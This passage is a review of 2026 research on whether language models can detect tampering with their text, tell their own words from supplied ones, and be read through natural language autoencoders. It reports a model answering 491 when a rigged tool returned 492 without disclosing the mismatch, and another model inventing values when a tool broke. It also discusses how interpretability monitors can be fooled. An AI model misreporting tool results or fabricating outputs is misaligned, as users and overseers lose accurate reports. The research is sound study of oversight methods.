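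The very low rate in the last row is partly due to the test's design. Nobody told the models that tampering was possible or asked them about it. The software also kept replacing words while the models tried to explain, and one wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The software mostly left "the" unchanged directly after a quotation mark, so that a model could name the missing word. Johansson and Hall's participants, by contrast, could object in their own words. In two studies Cetoli cites, researchers altered a model's chain of thought and then asked whether anyone had changed it, and the models detected some of the changes.

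Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token the model gave probability p. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in a normal answer. A rise of 0.54 means the typical probability of each token fell by about 42%, since e^(−0.54) is about 0.58. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the odd word in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, with a rise of 0.18, remarked on it in 46%.

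Cetoli takes the rise in surprisal to show that every model registers the swap internally, even when its reply doesn't mention it. That goes a little too far, because strange text makes the next word harder to predict no matter who wrote it. The rise doesn't show that the model distinguished a foreign word from one of its own. An experimenter could check by putting the same garbled sentences in a user's message. If surprisal rose just as much there, it would be a response to odd text rather than to tampering.

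The models were also small enough to run on one graphics card, and some ran at reduced precision, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models.

### Telling its own words from supplied ones

Reality monitoring tests make a comparison that the word-swap test lacks, between a model's own words and someone else's. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave such a test to six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In each trial, the model either saw a complete pair of words and had to copy the second, or saw one word and a blank and had to fill the blank. It then labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own).

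In the first experiment, the question came right after each pair. In the second, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions, then saw only the first word of a pair and had to say where the second had come from. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| When the question came | Model's own words | Supplied words |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | From about 50% to 100%, depending on the model and setup |
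| After the whole list, no feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| After the whole list, with feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |

A model that always said "internal" would also get the perfect score, so the scores for supplied words show which models could tell the difference. Llama 3.3 70B got 94% to 100% of those words right. Gemma 3 12B got 47.9% in one setup, which is about chance.

Some of the errors with supplied words began when the model failed to copy the word. In one setup, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word in 63% of the trials with a supplied word. If it then called that word "internal", the researchers counted the answer as wrong, although it was arguably true of the word the model had written.

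The scores after the whole list also don't mean that the models remembered supplied words well and their own badly. They could have come from a general lean toward answering "external". Psychologists separate such a lean from real discrimination with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is how often a model labels its own words internal, and F is how often it labels supplied words internal. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the model cannot tell its own words from supplied ones. Without feedback, the average rates were H = 0.385 and F = 0.237, which give a d′ of about 0.4. Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ for each model and found that most values were near zero. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.01 with the shorter list and 1.62 with the longer one.

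Feedback on each answer removed the lean on average, but its effect varied by model. With the shorter list, the d′ of Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, so it tended to label its own words as supplied and supplied words as its own. Guessing would have produced a d′ near zero, so the model evidently had some information about the source of each word but gave the answers the wrong way round.

People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they were given, and Ranjan and colleagues see the same pattern in models as support for Johnson and Raye's theory that people infer a memory's source from its qualities. But the list stayed in the conversation, so a model didn't need to infer anything from the quality of a memory. It could find the first word in the user's messages and check whether a second word or a blank came after it. The "delay" only added text between the pair and the question.

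So the failure was probably in the lookup. The models had also copied out the supplied words, so both kinds of word appeared in their replies, and only the user's messages showed which words were supplied. The experiment also used the software's default context length, so the oldest pairs may have dropped out of some conversations. In that case, the right answer would have been "I don't know", which wasn't one of the options.

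When models were tested after the whole list, their confidence ratings on a six-point scale didn't predict whether an answer was right, and depended far more on which model was answering. In the immediate test, however, correct answers came with higher confidence.

### Borrowed diagnoses

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to a model's wrong answers. It measures the model's certainty in its word choices, how much it elaborates, and how far its reported confidence differs from its actual confidence. The model, a small one with 1.5 billion parameters, answered trivia questions with and without reasoning first.

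Without reasoning, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning, it attempted all of them, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%, which the study divides into 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked. A score based only on accuracy would have shown the improvement but not that the model went from mostly declining to answer to mostly making things up. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose from about 10% to 17%.

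The clinical labels fit less well. Every answer here was a reply to a question, so none was spontaneous in Kopelman's sense. The study uses "spontaneous" for confident, elaborate answers, so the label describes their style rather than what prompted them. The questions were also about general knowledge, not the model's own past.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) takes its name from a condition in which patients don't know that they are paralyzed. Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but can make the model worse. The researchers ran four models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight and asked each version whether anything was wrong with it, whether it was quantized, and how many bits it used.

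The models couldn't identify the precision they were running at. Their answers were about the same at 8 bits as at 16, and at 4 bits some answers changed, but not in a consistent direction. Yet a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell the three versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy, starting from the first quantized layer, so the network contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect.

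The team then tried to copy the video treatment that restored awareness in a few patients, by showing each model text it had written earlier. This made no consistent difference. A video of someone failing to lift an arm shows the problem plainly, but the models' text contained almost no sign of it. A classifier trained to sort the text by precision was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, a model that saw texts from all three versions side by side could pick out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but it still couldn't reliably identify the precision behind a single text.

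Training did teach the models to answer from their activations. Izawa and colleagues fitted one small add-on to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of each model and trained it to state the right number of bits. The add-on soon scored 100%, even on wordings of the question not used in training. But it failed on models quantized by another method, or by the same method with a different setting, reporting 8-bit models as 16-bit. It had learned to match a few internal patterns to the right labels but had not gained a general ability to detect that something was wrong.

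These models gave wrong answers, but unlike a patient who blames arthritis for an arm that won't move, they weren't making excuses for a failure that anyone could see. The patient has also had a working arm to compare with the paralyzed one, whereas a 4-bit model has never run at 16 bits within the conversation. Izawa and colleagues say the causes also differ, because brain damage disrupted a monitoring system that used to work in patients, whereas language models probably never developed one.

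## Translating activations into text, and the translator's own inventions, 2026

Izawa and colleagues' classifier could detect from a model's activations how many bits per weight the model was using, but only because the researchers had decided in advance what to look for. Someone investigating a strange answer often doesn't know what to look for. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in ordinary English without being given a specific property to detect. Researchers have used them to help find out where a misreported tool result came from. But the descriptions also include made-up details about the text the model was reading, a problem much like the one they are meant to help investigate.

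### From activation to English and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of one language model. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer. The verbalizer receives that activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

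Nobody knows for certain what an activation represents, so the researchers can't grade the description itself. They can measure how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the verbalizer and reconstructor together to minimize the average squared distance between the two:

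L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error that would come from ignoring the description and always guessing the average. An FVE of 0 is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of what guessing the average would leave.

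Plain copies of the target model do badly at this; the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore began with a warm start. For each of many text snippets, Claude Opus 4.5 summarized what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end. The team then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer when the reconstructor's output was close to the original activation, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style helped keep the descriptions readable.

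The training loss does not require descriptions to be true, but some have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote anything in it, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. These mentions led researchers to faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

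### A tool returns 492 and the model reports 491

While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, the team gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool for running code. They had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that users couldn't see tool outputs, but that it should report the results accurately. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

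The answer is correct, so the user would have no reason to complain. But a user who asked for a calculation by tool would wrongly assume that the tool returned 491. The log shows the mismatch but not where the 491 came from. The model might have misread the result, recalculated after seeing a number that looked wrong, or worked out the answer before it called the tool.

The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the problem and later went back to that value instead of using the tool's 492. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before any tool call. These features and one for 492 both contributed to the final answer, but the earlier value had more influence.

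In this case, evidence from inside the network could distinguish a result the model had observed from one it had generated. Such evidence would be even more useful if the tool had returned 491, because the log would then look the same whether the model had copied the tool's result or ignored it, while an attribution graph might still show the difference. People make the same kind of judgment in reality monitoring, but here the researchers made it rather than the model. They don't report asking Opus 4.6 where its number came from.

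The descriptions also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the conflict and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph confirms where the number came from, but it doesn't test this interpretation, which depends on the descriptions alone. A single transcript also doesn't show how often models override their tools.

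### Details that were never in the text

The same team gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". One description of the activation at the end of that line quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. In another test, the verbalizer read an activation from a passage about Korean historical records and named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

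*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text which said that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The verbalizer had evidently recovered that the text was giving someone's real name, and perhaps something about the spelling, but it had to make up the name.

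Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare the claims in such descriptions with the text. Zhang and Turner (2026) give the results for Opus 4.6 in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Of the claims about themes, 64% were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

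The team also ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim about the final token was more often true if it appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Anthropic therefore advises people to read descriptions for their themes and to confirm important findings by another method. Recurrence is useful but isn't independent confirmation. The same verbalizer reads every token, and neighboring activations have most of their context in common, so the verbalizer could easily repeat a mistake.

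More training did not reduce false claims. In Anthropic's runs, their rate stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. But when Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

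They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the autoencoders' claims. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because the judges differed and "unsupported" includes reasonable guesses. But they make it hard to treat a high FVE as a sign of accuracy. Zhang and Turner point out that the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made more accurate claims than theirs despite a lower FVE (0.61 against 0.70).

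All these error rates are for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

### Why a good reconstruction allows false details

The text that produced an activation can't be fully recovered from that activation alone. The target model uses the activation at a token mainly to predict what comes next, which may not require every name and date in the passage. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that simple probes recovered specific facts from Qwen2.5-7B's activations only about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. The activation therefore probably lacks many details that a description might mention.

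The verbalizer still has to write several short passages, and the warm start probably makes it more likely to include details. Opus 4.5 could see the text when it wrote the example summaries, and it was invited to quote from it. The verbalizer learned to write as if it could see the text too, but it receives only one activation. A fluent language model can easily supply a likely name or quotation that fits the theme.

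The reconstructor is only a weak check on these inventions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Dingeto replaced individual claims with false alternatives, which clearly worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a minimum, because the method also missed most cases of a topic that Dingeto knew to be present. But paraphrasing a description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstruction score depends mainly on the gist.

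*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separately tests whether a reconstructor can match a description to the right activation and whether it can tell a true description of that activation from a nearly identical false one. Denamganaï had the reconstructor turn each candidate description into an activation and selected the description whose result was closest to the real activation. This method selected the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it selected the original description only 60.2% of the time, which could be little better than chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

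The experiment assumed that the verbalizer's original description was true. This is a serious weakness, because Lek and colleagues judged 92.6% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder to be unsupported or contradicted. Some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, so that neither version was true. The 60.2% could therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. This problem doesn't affect the perfect score on the other comparisons, which required only that a description fit its own activation better than another activation.

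Zhang and Turner give the clearest evidence that reconstruction doesn't require truth. They repeated the warm start with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version, although 99.3% of its claims were false. This was possible partly because Claude had almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor relies most on the part of the description about that word. The false statements may also have followed patterns that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

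In another of their experiments, every warm-start summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping to rebuild any of them. An invented detail that varies with the text can help, so training does not discourage it.

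### Does identifying an activation explain it?

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld raise a broader objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that even a perfect reconstruction would show only that a description picks out the right activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

A description might link an activation to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and add that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation. Someone could then delete the part about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score. If the replacement did move the rebuilt activation, the change in score would depend on how far it moved, not on whether the claim was true.

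The deletion experiment doesn't answer this, because every claim in it was about the text, not the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld also note that deleting a false claim did more harm when the claim was related to the text than when it wasn't. We would expect this if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right topic.

The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and used the edit to change the model's behavior. Opus 4.6 normally finished the carrot couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned that rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results:

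Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added this difference to the model's activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

As in concept injection, α sets the strength. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat." Entirely replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

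Adding a pattern for "mouse" may simply make the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment is harder to explain this way. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random pattern did, although the edit hadn't named any number to write. The result is fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behavior, and the team couldn't reproduce the original preference for even numbers with the public version of the model.

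Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words affected the model, but don't think this makes the reconstruction score evidence that a description is accurate. In their view, a word like "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different activation, which shows that the word picks something out, but not what that activation does. The team learned that by steering the model and watching its output. A word that picked out the same activation but described it wrongly would have scored just as well.

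They also offer a more modest reading of the reward experiment, in which the added pattern may carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that the activation influences the choice of number, but not whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency toward certain outputs.

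Their answer is convincing about the score, but they concede that steering can test a claim about an activation's role, and they propose using it routinely. A researcher would edit the part of a description that concerns the role and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score gives that part no support, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and compare its behavior with what the description predicts. They also want claims that identify an activation listed separately from claims about what it does.

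They argue that independent checks are missing where people most want to use these tools, such as when a model may have a concealed goal. This is true of any check that requires already knowing the goal. Steering requires only a prediction about behavior, so it could still expose some wrong descriptions, though different accounts of a goal might predict the same behavior.

### Attempts to reduce the inventions

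Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstruction rewards. The standard method uses a single best guess at the activation, so a description can add useful information and get no reward for it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly rules out up and down. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best single guess does not improve and the description gets no reward.

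Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the description and rewards the verbalizer when the description helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, knowing that the original was horizontal now helps. The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell:

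| Target model | Standard reconstruction | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims were still unsupported, as the method still pays for whatever wording helps recover the activation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy directly. A judge read the original text and several possible continuations, then scored the description's claims against them. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became less common mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. For one snippet, "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC" became "Music listing involving release or artist context". When they applied the reward only for a short phase at the end, accuracy improved substantially with only a small increase in vagueness, but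 the autoencoder became less sensitive to injected concepts.

The judge's instructions were to neither reward nor penalize claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. So the training puts no direct pressure on the claims Šekrst and Geld are concerned about. A verbalizer might become more careful in general, or it might learn to be accurate only about things the judge can check.

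Dingeto instead trained the target model so that chosen information would remain readable in its activations. In an experiment on Pythia-160M, a very small model, a separate probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies but keep a high reconstruction score, the figure was still 95%, but it fell to 51%, about chance, for the probe on the ordinary model. The approach works only for information chosen in advance, and it requires changing the model being studied. Denamganaï suggests training the verbalizer to distinguish true descriptions from close false rivals, but has not tested this.

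### Looking for a fabrication from inside

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions can reveal that an agent made up a result. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, such as looking up an identifier or a citation. They kept the tasks in which the model reliably invented the missing value without admitting it, and ran the verbalizer on activations from the invented part. A judge then checked the descriptions for signs that the value was made up, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of the descriptions from transcripts without fabrications.

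A positive reading is therefore a good reason to check the log. It is weaker evidence that the model knew it was inventing something, because "mock" might mean only that the value looked like sample data. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

Other tests suggest that these descriptions are better at revealing what information a model has than why it acted. Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly. But none of the improvements to the autoencoder made it clearly better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

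Karvonen and colleagues found a similar limit: natural language autoencoders gave no advantage over reading the transcript when predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfectly accurate translation would often leave out the cause of an answer, and researchers would still have to test a suspected cause by changing it and running the model again.
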